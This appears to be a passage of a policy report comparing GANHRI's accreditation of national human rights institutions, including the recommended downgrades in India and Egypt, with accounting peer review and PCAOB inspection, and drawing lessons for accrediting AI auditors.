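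These answers support the committee's insistence on a proper legal basis and protection from dismissal, but give less support to its emphasis on drawing members from many parts of society. However, the survey measures opinion, and heads of these institutions have an obvious interest in being hard to dismiss. The paper treats the Paris Principles as a baseline for designing an institution, not a measure of its effectiveness. SDG16 Now, by contrast, calls them authoritative and reliable metrics of independence, investigatory powers, mandate and capacity. They may be authoritative, since the General Assembly adopted them, but showing that they are a reliable measure would take evidence such as a second examination could provide.

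Governments can also satisfy a written standard selectively. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) uses the same 22 safeguards to compare the wording of the Paris Principles with the institutions that states created. Both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian states did less or nothing where the wording was flexible. In the paper's data, specifying a task flexibly appeared to be no better than leaving it out.

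The 2017 results suggest that the safeguards help even where the government had no wish to be criticised. This supports a more hopeful reading than the one in which authoritarian governments adopt whatever an accreditor can easily check and avoid the rest, which would make A status a poor guide to substance. Indonesia's commission is the best example. Linos and Pegram describe how Suharto's autocratic government set it up in 1993 as a cynical ploy, and how it went on to investigate torture, prison conditions and crimes by the military. They credit its broad mandate, but also political opportunity and leadership, which no accreditor can write into a standard.

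The 2016 study strongly supports firm wording in standards for AI auditors. If a standard requires access to internal safety records "where appropriate", the companies that most need an audit are likely to use that phrase to usually refuse access.

Other research has often measured only whether a country had a national human rights institution, not how good it was. The political scientist Welch studied torture in 153 countries from 1981 to 2007 and found that, among states that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture, those with such an institution were substantially less likely to be egregious offenders. Torture usually happens in secret, and Welch's explanation is that these institutions give courts and campaigners the information they need to hold a government to its promises. The accreditation committee did not exist for two-thirds of the period Welch studied.

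Welch, DeMeritt and Conrad (2021), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutional Variation in National Human Rights Institutions (NHRIs)*, point out that earlier studies recorded only whether an institution existed, although institutions differ widely in their organisation, the rights they protect, their powers and how they appoint their members. To improve on those studies, they collected data on these differences from institutions' annual reports and websites. Researchers could use such data to ask whether A-status institutions act differently from B-status ones. The weakness of these sources is that institutions write their own annual reports, and a dormant institution may have an active website.

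Together, these studies give fairly good reason to think that human rights institutions can matter and that their legal design affects how well they work. They do not establish that an institution graded A performs better than a similar one graded B, which a government or donor relying on the grade would want to know.

### Who applies, and what causes what

Even a clear difference between A-status and B-status institutions would be hard to interpret. A government that respects human rights is more likely to set up a strong institution, fund it properly and leave it alone. The country would then have both an A-status institution and a good record, though the institution might have contributed little to that record.

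*Explaining institutional strength* (Lacatus, 2018) provides evidence that outside pressure can have a similar effect. Lacatus compared the durability and enforcement powers of institutions in 50 states in Europe and its neighbourhood. The strongest predictor of increased strength was European Union membership conditionality, the requirement that countries make certain reforms before joining. But a government that wants to join usually has to reform its courts and police as well. If the police then torture fewer people, it is difficult to say how much of the improvement is due to the human rights institution.

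Statistical controls for wealth and democracy reduce this problem but do not remove it, because two countries with the same democracy score may have governments with quite different attitudes to criticism. Linos and Pegram found an effect within authoritarian and transition regimes, which helps because it cannot simply reflect the difference between democracies and dictatorships. But even among authoritarian governments, the more tolerant ones may grant more safeguards.

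Self-selection also affects the compliance figures. Institutions do not have to apply for accreditation, and those that expect to fail may choose not to. This would raise the share of applicants that pass without making any institution more independent.

The committee's recent results suggest that most A grades go to institutions that already had one. It conducted 66 reviews between October 2022 and June 2024. According to the UN Secretary-General, it recommended A status in 39 of them and B status in 4. It also recommended removing the status of two institutions and suspending that of another, and it refused status to the Dominican Republic's institution. The other 19 reviews ended without a grade, in some cases because the committee deferred its decision. Of the 47 reviews with a definite result, 83 per cent led to an A.

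The five new applicants did much worse. Pakistan's commission got an A, Belgium's federal institute and Türkiye's institution got Bs, the Dominican Republic's got neither, and the committee deferred its decision on Chad's. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Sweden's new institute went straight to an A later in 2024. If the difference is real, established institutions may do better because earlier reviews have already made them fix their faults. The committee may also find it easier to refuse an A to a newcomer than to take one away from a fellow member.

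Designers of accreditation schemes would learn more from following the same institutions over time than from comparing countries in a single year. If an institution's work deteriorated and the committee then lowered its grade, the committee was detecting a real change. If the work deteriorated only after the downgrade, losing the status may itself have done harm, perhaps by giving the government an excuse to ignore the institution.

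### What the review histories could show

Some of the data needed for such a test is in GANHRI's charts, which give the dates of each institution's reviews and many of the outcomes. Counting the entries in the November 2024 chart gives some rates that are more informative than the pass share.

From 2008 the committee made 24 recommendations to downgrade an A-status institution to B. This count excludes Bosnia and Herzegovina's institution, which had only a provisional A when it received its warning. Three cases were still open in November 2024, and Afghanistan's ended when its commission was dissolved. The institution lost its A status in 12 of the other 20 cases and kept it in 8.

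| Result of a recommended downgrade | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Kept its A | Azerbaijan (2012), Ecuador, Greece, Luxembourg, Malaysia, Nepal (2011 and 2023), Rwanda |
| Lost its A and later regained it | Burundi, Honduras, Mauritania, Sri Lanka, Thailand |
| Lost its A and still had a B in November 2024 | Algeria, Azerbaijan (from 2018), Hungary, Nicaragua, Panama, Senegal, Venezuela |

A warning is therefore a serious threat, but the committee did not carry out the threat against 40 per cent of the institutions it warned. This may be the best thing about the scheme, if the threat persuaded governments to fix bad laws, or the committee may simply have backed down. Comparing the faults listed in each warning with what had changed a year later would show which happened.

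Institutions that regained A status took between about 18 months (Sri Lanka) and eight years (Honduras) to do so. Burundi's commission regained its A in 2021, but by 2024 the committee was again recommending a B. Actual losses of A status have been rare, at fewer than one a year between 2009 and 2022, although roughly 70 or more institutions held it throughout that period.

Deferral is much more common. At least 41 of the 91 institutions with A status in November 2024 had been deferred one or more times. Malawi's commission was deferred seven times in a row between March 2012 and May 2016 and kept its A status throughout. But some institutions, including those of Cameroon, Namibia and Zambia, requested deferral themselves, so the total includes simple postponements as well as unresolved concerns.

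Only A-status institutions must seek re-accreditation every five years. Of the 27 B grades in the 2024 chart, 18 were more than five years old. Tunisia's dated from November 2009, before the revolution that overthrew its government. Some of these institutions might now deserve an A and others might deserve neither grade, so the usual compliance figure compares fairly recent A grades with B grades that may be badly out of date.

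Gaps in the charts make even this simple counting unreliable. The 2019 chart shows Bulgaria's ombudsman rising from a B in 2011 to an A in 2019, but the 2024 chart gives both dates without mentioning the B. For Sri Lanka, the charts show a B in 2000 and another in 2007, whereas *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* lists 2007 as a downgrade, which would require an earlier A. Calculations of how often institutions rise or fall would therefore differ depending on the source.

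GANHRI could fix most of this by keeping a permanent entry for every application, including refusals. Each entry would give the old and new grades, the faults the committee found, who asked for any deferral, and what the institution had changed by the next review. Researchers could then check whether institutions with similar faults received similar grades, and whether those from regions with many A-status members fared better. The committee's session reports already contain much of this information, and each opens with a list of recommendations by institution. An accreditor of AI auditors could keep such a record from its first decision.

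## India and Egypt: two recommended downgrades

In autumn 2024 the accreditation committee recommended lowering Egypt's National Council for Human Rights from A status to B, and in March 2025 it recommended the same for India's National Human Rights Commission. The Egyptian council kept its A status in autumn 2025, when the legal reforms it had promised were still in draft. The Indian commission also retains its A status, and the result of its November 2026 review is pending.

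### India's reviews from 2006 to 2026

The Indian commission gained A status in 2006 and kept it in 2011, according to ThePrint's *From Manipur to concerns about autonomy*. Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026) dates the committee's first formal concerns to 2011. At the next review, in 2016, the committee deferred its decision. India Civil Watch (2022) lists the reasons as the criteria for choosing members, political appointments, a backlog of cases, and too little diversity among members and staff. The committee renewed the A status in 2017 but repeated that the commission might not fully comply.

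The Sub-Committee on Accreditation deferred India's case again in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 it recommended B status, which gave the commission the usual year before a downgrade takes effect.

India's commission challenged the recommendation with the support of the institutions of Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe (Human Rights Watch, 2025). That was just enough support to bring the challenge before GANHRI's Bureau. *India: GANHRI Members should sustain pressure for reforms* (2026), a letter from Amnesty International and ten other groups, reports that the Bureau rejected the challenge in December 2025 and returned the case to the committee, although the Indian commission's chairperson is a Bureau member.

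GANHRI then moved the final review from March to November 2026, so the commission had 20 months to respond instead of 12. The challenge had used up most of the original year, which may explain the postponement.

Justice Ujjal Bhuyan of India's Supreme Court said in a lecture on 4 December 2026 that GANHRI had accepted the downgrade, as Joshi (2026) reports in *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC*. The Bureau did reject the challenge to the recommendation, but the grade itself depends on the November review. A wait of some weeks is normal, since most results of the autumn 2023 session became final only a month after it ended.

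### Police officers on loan from the government

People complain to the Indian commission about beatings and killings by the police, among other things, and the commission's investigators are police officers. Under section 11 of the Protection of Human Rights Act of 1993, the central government must supply the commission with an officer of at least the rank of Director General of Police, and with whatever other officers it needs. These officers are on secondment, which means that their usual employer has lent them to the commission.

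The committee thinks that officers on loan from the police may not be impartial when the accused are police, and that victims may find it harder to get justice. These officers normally expect to return to the police, where colleagues and superiors may remember an unwelcome finding. Someone the police have beaten may also not want to describe it to another police officer, even an honest one. The committee objects to perceived conflicts of interest as well as real ones, so it did not have to prove that any particular investigation was biased.

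GANHRI raised the problem in November 2017 and again in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In March 2023, it asked the commission to press for an amendment to the Act and to change its investigative structure so that it appoints suitably qualified staff itself instead of receiving police from the government.

The commission has consistently defended the arrangement. According to GANHRI's text for 2024, the commission replied that it alone chose which officers to take, that they worked under its direction, and that it had investigated and sanctioned 792 police officers for human rights violations. Its investigators therefore seem to find against the police at least sometimes, but the figure is hard to interpret further without knowing the number of complaints or how many years it covers.

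The commission also argued that it took only officers with outstanding records, and that their experience helped it analyse forensic evidence. That experience is valuable, but the commission could get it without secondment, for example by hiring retired officers as its own employees. The committee's 2023 request would allow this. In 2025, however, the committee described its main concern more broadly, as police officers conducting human rights investigations at all. The commission might reasonably ask whether ending secondment is enough or whether it has to stop using police.

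By March 2025 it had drafted Regulation 47, which would let it include people other than police in its investigations, and had proposed a government rule to the same effect. It told the committee that the government had approved the rule in principle, and that it had also shared proposals for amending the Act. According to GANHRI's text for that session, the committee did not consider the regulation and the rule themselves because they arrived after the deadline. They would probably not have changed the outcome. The committee knew their purpose and thought them insufficient, since section 11 would still require the government to supply police officers.

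The Act had not changed by October 2026. The International Service for Human Rights, a nonprofit that supports human rights defenders, adds in *India’s national human rights institution is failing its responsibilities* (2026) that the commission's website still described an Investigation Division made up solely of police officers. Nine years after the committee first objected, the commission had proposed rules that would permit other investigators but had apparently not appointed any.

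An AI auditor that borrowed its testers from the company under audit would have the same fault. An accreditor could detect this from employment contracts, without reading any audit files. It is harder to judge an auditor whose staff used to work for the company or hope to work there later.

### The other complaints about India, and the replies

The government also provides the commission's most senior official, the Secretary General. The commission chooses from a list of candidates drawn up by the government, and it told the committee that it needs a senior officer who can coordinate with government agencies. GANHRI's text for 2024 acknowledges that the person appointed in June 2023 was a retired civil servant. A retired official has no future government career to protect. But ISHR reports that the Secretary General's term was extended for the third time in July 2026, and an official who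 depends on extensions still has a reason to please whoever grants them.

India's President appoints the commission's members on the advice of six politicians. GANHRI lists them as the Prime Minister, the home minister, the Speaker of the lower house, the deputy chair of the upper house and the leaders of the opposition in both houses. The committee wants vacancies advertised. The commission replied that nominations are open and that public advertisements might put off well-qualified people. One of the six standing commissioners' posts has been empty since 2018 and another since 2021, so it is hard to argue that the present method finds candidates well.

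In March 2025 only one standing commissioner and 93 of the 339 staff were women. The commission pointed out that 31 of its last 43 recruits were women (GANHRI's figures for that session). This is a real improvement in staff recruitment, which the commission controls. It cannot appoint commissioners, but it can lobby for better appointments and said it had done so.

The committee objected to the commission's conduct as well as its formal structure. In May 2023 violence broke out in the north-eastern state of Manipur, killing more than 200 people and displacing nearly 60,000. According to ThePrint, the committee faulted the commission for not investigating on the ground before the Supreme Court set up its own inquiry that July. GANHRI's text records the commission's answer that it had stayed out because of the inquiry and had instead monitored relief and compensation. That explains the commission's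 conduct from July onwards, but not in the two months before the inquiry.

The committee accepted that the commission dealt with many individual cases, but thought it had done too little, and spoken out too rarely, about recurring problems such as deaths in custody and the treatment of religious minorities.

Front Line Defenders and the other groups behind the October 2026 submission concede that the commission now opens more cases on its own initiative and publicises its work better, but they call these changes cosmetic. Their best example is the commission's redesigned website, which displays large totals of complaints and closed cases but no longer gives figures for deaths in custody. The commission still collects some data of this kind. In his December lecture, Justice Bhuyan cited the commission's count of 192 deaths in 2025 in police "encounters", the Indian term for shootings that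 the police describe as gunfights.

India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, said in October 2026 that the commission had become a trusted place for people with grievances, and that such an institution gains influence by earning credibility over time (Business Standard's *NHRC has grown into trusted address for aggrieved, says CJI Surya Kant* (2026)). He was speaking in connection with its foundation day, an occasion for praise. Still, his description and the committee's criticism could both be fair if the commission handles individual complaints well.

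According to the letter from Amnesty International and others, the commission's chairperson suggested revamping the Paris Principles, which in his view deal mostly with "cosmetic" matters such as formal structures and public statements. He also suggested replacing GANHRI as the accreditor. The groups call that proposal self-serving, which is hard to dispute because his institution was awaiting GANHRI's verdict. His criticism of the Principles deserves more consideration, since there is no good evidence that institutions with A status perform better than similar ones with B status. But it is a weak defence of the Indian commission in particular, because the concerns about Manipur and deaths in custody are substantive.

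### Egypt's reviews up to the recommended downgrade

Egypt's council received A status in 2006. The committee repeatedly deferred the council's re-accreditation from October 2011 until May 2018, according to Committee for Justice's *NCHR Evaluation Report 2024* (2024).

When the committee renewed the council's A status in 2018, it had received information raising concerns about how effectively the council dealt with torture, enforced disappearances and the protection of human rights defenders. In its text for that session, GANHRI encouraged the council to do more. In autumn 2023 the committee repeated these concerns in almost the same words, but this time treated them as grounds for deferring renewal for 12 months.

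According to GANHRI's 2023 report, the council said it had made 15 visits to places of detention since the start of the year, in a country with more than 150 of them, and it gave notice before each visit. It had received 3,000 complaints, but the committee did not know what kinds of violation they concerned. The council had also failed to publish annual reports for 2020 to 2022, preparing one consolidated report instead.

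The Egyptian council's decision-making body included party politicians. Outside groups pointed out that the council's vice-president was working as a campaign manager in the presidential election. The council replied that the politicians showed how well it represented Egyptian society. The Paris Principles partly support this argument, since they allow members from parliament, but the committee takes the stricter view that neither government representatives nor members of parliament should take part in an institution's decisions.

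The deferral ran out at the session of September and October 2024, for which Alkarama (2024), another human rights group, had prepared a submission. The committee then recommended B status. GANHRI's text gives the reasons:

- party politicians still sat among the members;
- the council could not visit prisons unannounced;
- it needed Parliament's approval before it could accept outside funding;
- the law did not protect members from prosecution for their official work;
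- the selection process did not require vacancies to be advertised or uniform criteria.

The council answered most of these points. It said it gave notice of prison visits on the same day, Parliament approved funding immediately on request, and no member had been prosecuted for official acts. It added that the prosecution of one former member, a human rights defender, was unrelated to her role there. But the committee was concerned with what the law allowed the authorities to do, and these answers describe only how they had behaved so far. Even a few hours' notice may be enough to move a prisoner or clean a cell.

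The council also said it was drafting amendments to its law. The committee noted that it had heard about these amendments a year earlier and that they appeared to have made no further progress.

It added that the Egyptian authorities had tried to approach committee members about the case through their countries' representations. It did not report what the authorities had said or whether any member had replied, but it reminded the council that institutions must stay independent.

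### The decision to keep Egypt's A status

The reform advanced a little during the one-year grace period. In August 2025, Egypt's prime minister reviewed proposed changes to the council's law, Amwal Al Ghad reported. In October, the House of Representatives gave the council a draft, and the council presented its comments to the Speaker, according to the council (NCHR). The committee considered the case that same month and let the council keep its A status.

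In its announcement of 5 November, NCHR (2025) presented the decision as a sign of international confidence in its independence and effectiveness. It mentioned its handling of complaints, visits to places of detention and work with civil society. It also said the committee had commended NCHR's efforts with the authorities to finish discussing the amendments in Parliament by the end of the year. The government gave a similar account. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt’s NCHR keeps top global status* attributes the result to concrete measures Egypt had already carried out.

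Eight human rights organisations disagreed with the decision, arguing in the Egyptian Human Rights Forum's *Civil Society Organizations Question GANHRI’s Continued “A Status” Accreditation* that it appears to have rested largely on confidential draft amendments, which neither the public nor independent groups had been able to examine. They saw no change in the council's legal framework, independence or work on violations.

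The council's announcement partly supports them. If it is accurate, the committee gave the council credit for amendments that Parliament had not passed. The announcement does not show that the amendments decided the case, since the council had also reported on its other work. GANHRI's text for October 2025 mentions complaints, detention monitoring, public statements and a call for a moratorium on the death penalty, and recommends that the council continue to strengthen its efforts. At the same session the committee again raised the rule on approval of outside funding, which GANHRI's *NHRI Accreditation Database* lists under that date, so it evidently thought that some faults from 2024 remained.

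Some of the factual disagreements should have been easy to resolve. The eight organisations count ten prison visits by the council in 2022, two in 2023 and none in the first quarter of 2024. The council had reported 15 visits to the committee for 2023 alone. The two sides may have been counting different things, because a police cell is a place of detention but not a prison. The committee could have settled the matter by requesting and publishing a list of dates and places.

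No new law had passed by the end of 2025. On 25 June 2026, NCHR (2026) reported that its board had met the previous evening to discuss draft amendments then before the House. The council's president welcomed the amendments as in line with the committee's recommendations.

In January 2026 human rights groups wrote to GANHRI objecting to both the procedure and the substance of the decision (MENA Rights Group, *Civil society flags procedural and substantive flaws in SCA’s decision*, 2026). As outsiders, they had no right of appeal. In a statement, the Egyptian Human Rights Forum asks GANHRI to publish its full reasons and to review the council again in 2027. Otherwise the next review might not come until 2030.

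### What a promise of reform is worth

A fair comparison of India and Egypt has to allow for the stage each case had reached, though critics of the Egyptian decision could easily accuse the committee of treating the two countries differently.

| Review | Reform on offer | Law at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, autumn 2024 | Amendments that the council said it was drafting | Unchanged | B recommended, with a year's grace |
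| India, March 2025 | Internal regulation, proposed rule and proposals to amend the Act | Unchanged | B recommended, with a year's grace |
| Egypt, October 2025 | Draft amendments from the House | Unchanged | A kept |
| India, November 2026 | No amendment passed by October 2026 | Unchanged in October | Pending |

At the first stage the committee treated the two institutions alike, refusing to accept promises from either. The Indian case has only now reached the stage at which Egypt's council kept its A, so the November result will be the first test of whether the committee is consistent there too. If India's commission loses its A, it can point out that Egypt's council kept one without a new law. The committee could reply that Egypt's parliament was at least considering changes to the law, while the Indian commission's main proposals would leave section 11 in place.

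GANHRI's rules favour a stricter approach than the one it took with Egypt. An institution under warning has to show its "continued conformity" with the Paris Principles. A draft law is little evidence of whether the institution complies now. It shows what the institution may look like later, and parliament may amend the draft or never vote on it.

One argument for leniency is that human rights institutions cannot pass laws. Argentina's institution had been without a permanent head since 2009 because politicians could not agree on one, and in 2019 the committee asked the Bureau how long it could keep its A status. The Bureau set no fixed limit, provided that the institution was taking steps to get the post filled and otherwise complied with the principles. That seems fair when politicians are at fault and the institution is doing its job. It fits Egypt's council less well, because the committee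 also criticised the council's own work on torture and disappearances.

The committee could also have waited for the law, as it had with South Korea's commission. In 2023 it renewed the A of Australia's commission after parliament had passed an act requiring the government to advertise appointments and make them on merit. A downgrade would not have had to be permanent either, as Sri Lanka's case shows. Taking the A away might have removed the government's incentive to finish the reform, but so might letting the council keep it, and the slow progress since is consistent with the second possibility.

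An accreditor of AI auditors should need to rely less on promises. An auditor can usually end a conflict of interest or publish its methods without waiting for a parliament, and the accreditor can withhold approval until it does. The exception is access to an AI company's systems and records, which depends on the company. If the accreditor gives credit for a promised change in access, it should publish the promise and set a date on which the accreditation lapses if the change hasn't been made.

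### Patience and political weight

The committee does not drop a complaint. At four reviews it asked India's commission to end the secondment of police, and it raised the rule on outside funding with Egypt's council in 2023, 2024 and 2025. It is also very patient. India's commission has kept its A status for 15 years since the first formal concerns, and Egypt's council kept its A status through seven years of deferrals.

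Most of the visible changes came when a downgrade to B status was close or had already been recommended. In 2024 the Indian commission did not tell the committee about any steps it had taken on the earlier recommendations about police. A year later, after a second consecutive deferral, it had a draft regulation and a proposed rule. In Egypt, the House produced its draft in the year after the downgrade recommendation. The Indian commission also became more open about its record. In October 2024 two networks of NGOs complained that its website did not mention the deferrals, according to Counterview's *NHRC failing to 'effectively address' human rights violations* (2024). A year later the commission added them, along with the recommended downgrade, as The Wire noted. The timing suggests that threatening a downgrade works better than recommending changes, although other pressures may have contributed.

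The public record gives only limited support for explaining these outcomes by the two countries' political weight. Egyptian officials did approach committee members, but the committee disclosed the approach in the same text that set out the council's lack of independence, and it recommended a B. India's commission had a seat on the Bureau and enough allies to get a hearing there, but it lost. Lobbying may have saved Egypt's A in 2025, and India's standing may have won it the extra eight months, but nobody has published evidence of either.

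The record does show a weakness in the rules on downgrades. They allowed the head of India's commission to sit on GANHRI's governing body while proposing to rewrite the principles and replace the accreditor.

A downgrade also looks more serious from outside than it is. With a B, the commission would lose its vote in GANHRI, but India would keep its votes at the UN. ThePrint nevertheless warned that India might lose voting rights in key human rights forums. GANHRI is an association of the institutions themselves, though Justice Bhuyan described the downgrade as the verdict of the United Nations, and Cairo Governorate places GANHRI under the authority of the UN human rights office. The confusion probably helps the committee, because a government that believes the UN is judging it has more reason to change its law, but it also has more reason to lobby the four institutions that decide.

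## Accounting firms that reviewed each other, and the regulator that followed

American accounting firms reviewed one another for 25 years under rules written by their own association. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, Congress gave the job of checking public companies' auditors to a regulator with its own inspectors. Firms that audit private companies still review one another.

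### How the firms reviewed each other

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main association, set up the peer review scheme in 1977, when congressional hearings on failed audits raised the prospect of direct regulation. According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), the scheme's roughly 1,200 member firms audited some 17,000 public companies. Each firm had a review every three years. The board's five members, who had backgrounds in business, law and government, oversaw the scheme on the public's behalf, and the firms' dues funded the board.

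A firm could ask the AICPA to appoint a review team, go to an association of accounting firms, or choose another firm to do the review. Nearly all chose another firm. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, and single firms had carried out 914 of them. The AICPA did not let two firms review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had. The reviewing firm also needed to have passed its own most recent review, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

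Reviewers assessed a firm's system of quality control. They looked at how it kept staff independent of clients, trained them, decided which clients to accept, supervised audits and checked its own work. They interviewed staff and read the working papers of a sample of finished audits, but did not repeat the audit work. They then gave the whole firm one of four verdicts, which the AICPA published:

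- clean, if they found no significant weakness;
- unmodified with weaknesses, if the weaknesses were significant but not serious;
- modified, if there were serious weaknesses;
- adverse, if the weaknesses were very serious.

The two worst verdicts were uncommon. Of the 256 firms with public clients reviewed in 2000–2001, about 14, or between 5 and 6 per cent, had received one of them at their previous review. This estimate is based on the Public Oversight Board's statement that its staff attended the reviews of three such firms, or 21 per cent of them. Reviewers could be blunt with small firms. In one adverse opinion that Hilary and Lennox quote, five of the six audits examined were substandard.

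The largest firms did better. CMA Australia's *KPMG Caught Out by US Watchdog* cites a Senate committee as finding that no major firm had received an adverse or qualified report in 25 years. "Major" can only mean the very largest firms here, because Ernst & Young gave a modified opinion in 2001 to McGladrey & Pullen, a firm just below them in size. PricewaterhouseCoopers received an unmodified opinion for its 2000 review. In January 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had announced that the firm's own investigation had found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules, of varying seriousness.

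After a poor review, the AICPA's committee could make a firm hire an outside consultant or accept closer monitoring. Expulsion was rare and slow. One firm received an adverse report on its 1999 review and agreed to remedies but did not carry them out, and the AICPA did not expel it until December 2001.

### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, was Enron's auditor. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte reviewed Andersen again in 2001.

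According to the Public Oversight Board's report, Enron announced in November 2001, less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings to Andersen, that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years and the first half of 2001. Deloitte then did extra work, which Andersen had also requested. It examined a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron and had not been in the original selection. It also studied Andersen's policies and training on the matters behind Enron's corrections, including special purpose entities, the separate companies that Enron had used to keep debts off its books.

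Deloitte did not examine the Enron audits themselves. The scheme's standards normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, and Andersen was by then being sued over Enron. The rule probably existed because the profession had no legal power to keep its investigations confidential, so a reviewer's criticisms could have become evidence in court. But it excluded the audits that most needed review. A separate AICPA committee considered alleged audit failures, but it did not interview the people who had done the audits and only occasionally read their working papers.

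Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified opinion but criticized its documentation, its communication with clients' audit committees, and the letters in which a client's managers vouch for what they have told the auditor (Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002)). The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review, including visits to most of the offices Deloitte examined, and agreed with Deloitte's opinion.

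Deloitte may well have followed the rules. An unmodified opinion gave reasonable assurance about a firm's quality controls, but not about any particular audit. Few investors would have read it that way a month after Enron's bankruptcy. A federal jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing by the end of August, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

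Other safeguards failed along with peer review. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002) found that Enron's directors, stock analysts and credit rating agencies had also missed or ignored the problems. The SEC, which had the legal powers the peer reviewers lacked, had not reviewed any of Enron's financial filings after 1997.

### A watchdog that depended on the firms' money

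The scheme had been losing credibility before Enron. In January 2000, at the SEC's request, the Public Oversight Board began a special review of the firms' compliance with independence rules. That May, the AICPA section that the firms belonged to refused to pay for it. The five largest firms then agreed to a narrower review, but in January 2002 the board was still waiting for documents it had requested the previous July. The board's new charter also capped its annual budget at $5.2 million. The board voted to disband in January 2002, after learning that the SEC had discussed a new regulatory structure with the profession without including the board.

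GAO describes two further weaknesses that an expert panel identified in 2000. The quality control standards were so general that firms with weak practices could still pass. The panel also wanted reviewers to regard the Public Oversight Board as their main client, rather than the firm under review. The AICPA rejected this proposal.

The Paris Principles are also broadly worded, but human rights institutions cannot choose their reviewers as accounting firms could, which was the worst feature of the accounting scheme.

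### What Congress created in 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, signed on 30 July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002) describes a board of five full-time members appointed by the SEC. Only two are accountants, and none of the five may take money from accounting firms apart from ordinary pensions.

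A firm must register with the PCAOB to audit public companies. The PCAOB can fine a firm, bar individual auditors, and suspend or revoke a firm's registration. The AICPA's strongest sanction was to expel a member.

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a mandatory annual fee on public companies, set in proportion to their market value. The accounting firms therefore cannot cut off its funds, as they did to its predecessor. The SEC must approve its budget. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

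### An inspection, step by step

1. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public company clients every year, and the others at least once every three years.
2. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine. They have usually picked most of them because the company or the audit looked risky, and the rest at random. The firm gets advance notice but has no say in the choice.
3. The inspectors read the working papers for selected parts of each audit and question the people who did it. They also examine the firm's quality controls.
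4. They send the firm written comments on any faults, and the firm replies.
5. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to dispute it before the PCAOB's members, who may change it. Once they approve a final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review it.
6. The PCAOB publishes its findings on the audits without naming the companies. It keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the faults by then.

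In 2025, PCAOB inspectors examined 64 of Deloitte's audits and found serious deficiencies in three, all in how Deloitte tested the client's revenue or the client's controls over it (PCAOB 2026). The PCAOB published the report, dated 21 May 2026, on 13 August.

The last two steps both have consequences. In one announcement, the PCAOB (2026) released further parts of a firm's report because the firm had not dealt with its quality control problems in time, and amended a report after an SEC ruling. As in the human rights scheme, only the body under review can appeal.

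### The latest deficiency rates

The usual measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The opinion may concern the company's accounts or its internal controls over financial reporting.

A company's accounts can be correct even when its auditor skipped a check. For example, an auditor might rely on a company's sales report without checking that it is complete, and the sales figure could still be right. According to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. A missing check can matter even when the figures are right, because investors rely on the auditor having made it.

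Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, gives the rates for the 2025 inspections:

| Firm | Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 5% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

The overall rate for the six firms was 13 per cent (Center for Audit Quality, 2026). For the Big Four among them, it was 8 per cent, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2023.

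### Why these rates are not comparable with A status

In November 2024, 23 per cent of accredited human rights institutions lacked A status. The 13 per cent figure for accounting firms does not show that they are better than human rights institutions or that their examiners are more lenient.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the accounting figure is for audits and the human rights figure is for institutions. The accounting equivalent of accreditation is registration, and BDO and Grant Thornton remain registered although inspectors found fault with about a third of their inspected audits. GANHRI does not examine an institution's individual investigations, so it has no equivalent of a deficiency rate.

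The deficiency rate inspectors find also depends on which audits they choose. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits a year, of which 100 are risky and 900 are safer. If 20 of the risky audits and 18 of the safer ones are deficient, the true rate is 3.8 per cent. Inspectors who examine 50 risky audits and 14 safer ones will find about ten deficient, or 16 per cent. If they examine 14 risky audits and 50 safer ones the next year, they will find about four, or 6 per cent, although the firm's work is no better. GANHRI does not sample this way, since it reviews every institution that applies.

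Like any pass share, neither figure establishes how often the examiners are right.

### Whether inspection improved audits

Some of the best evidence comes from countries that refused to let the PCAOB inspect firms on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and compared those the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weak internal controls, and their clients' earnings showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the difference. But the study did not compare PCAOB inspection with peer review.

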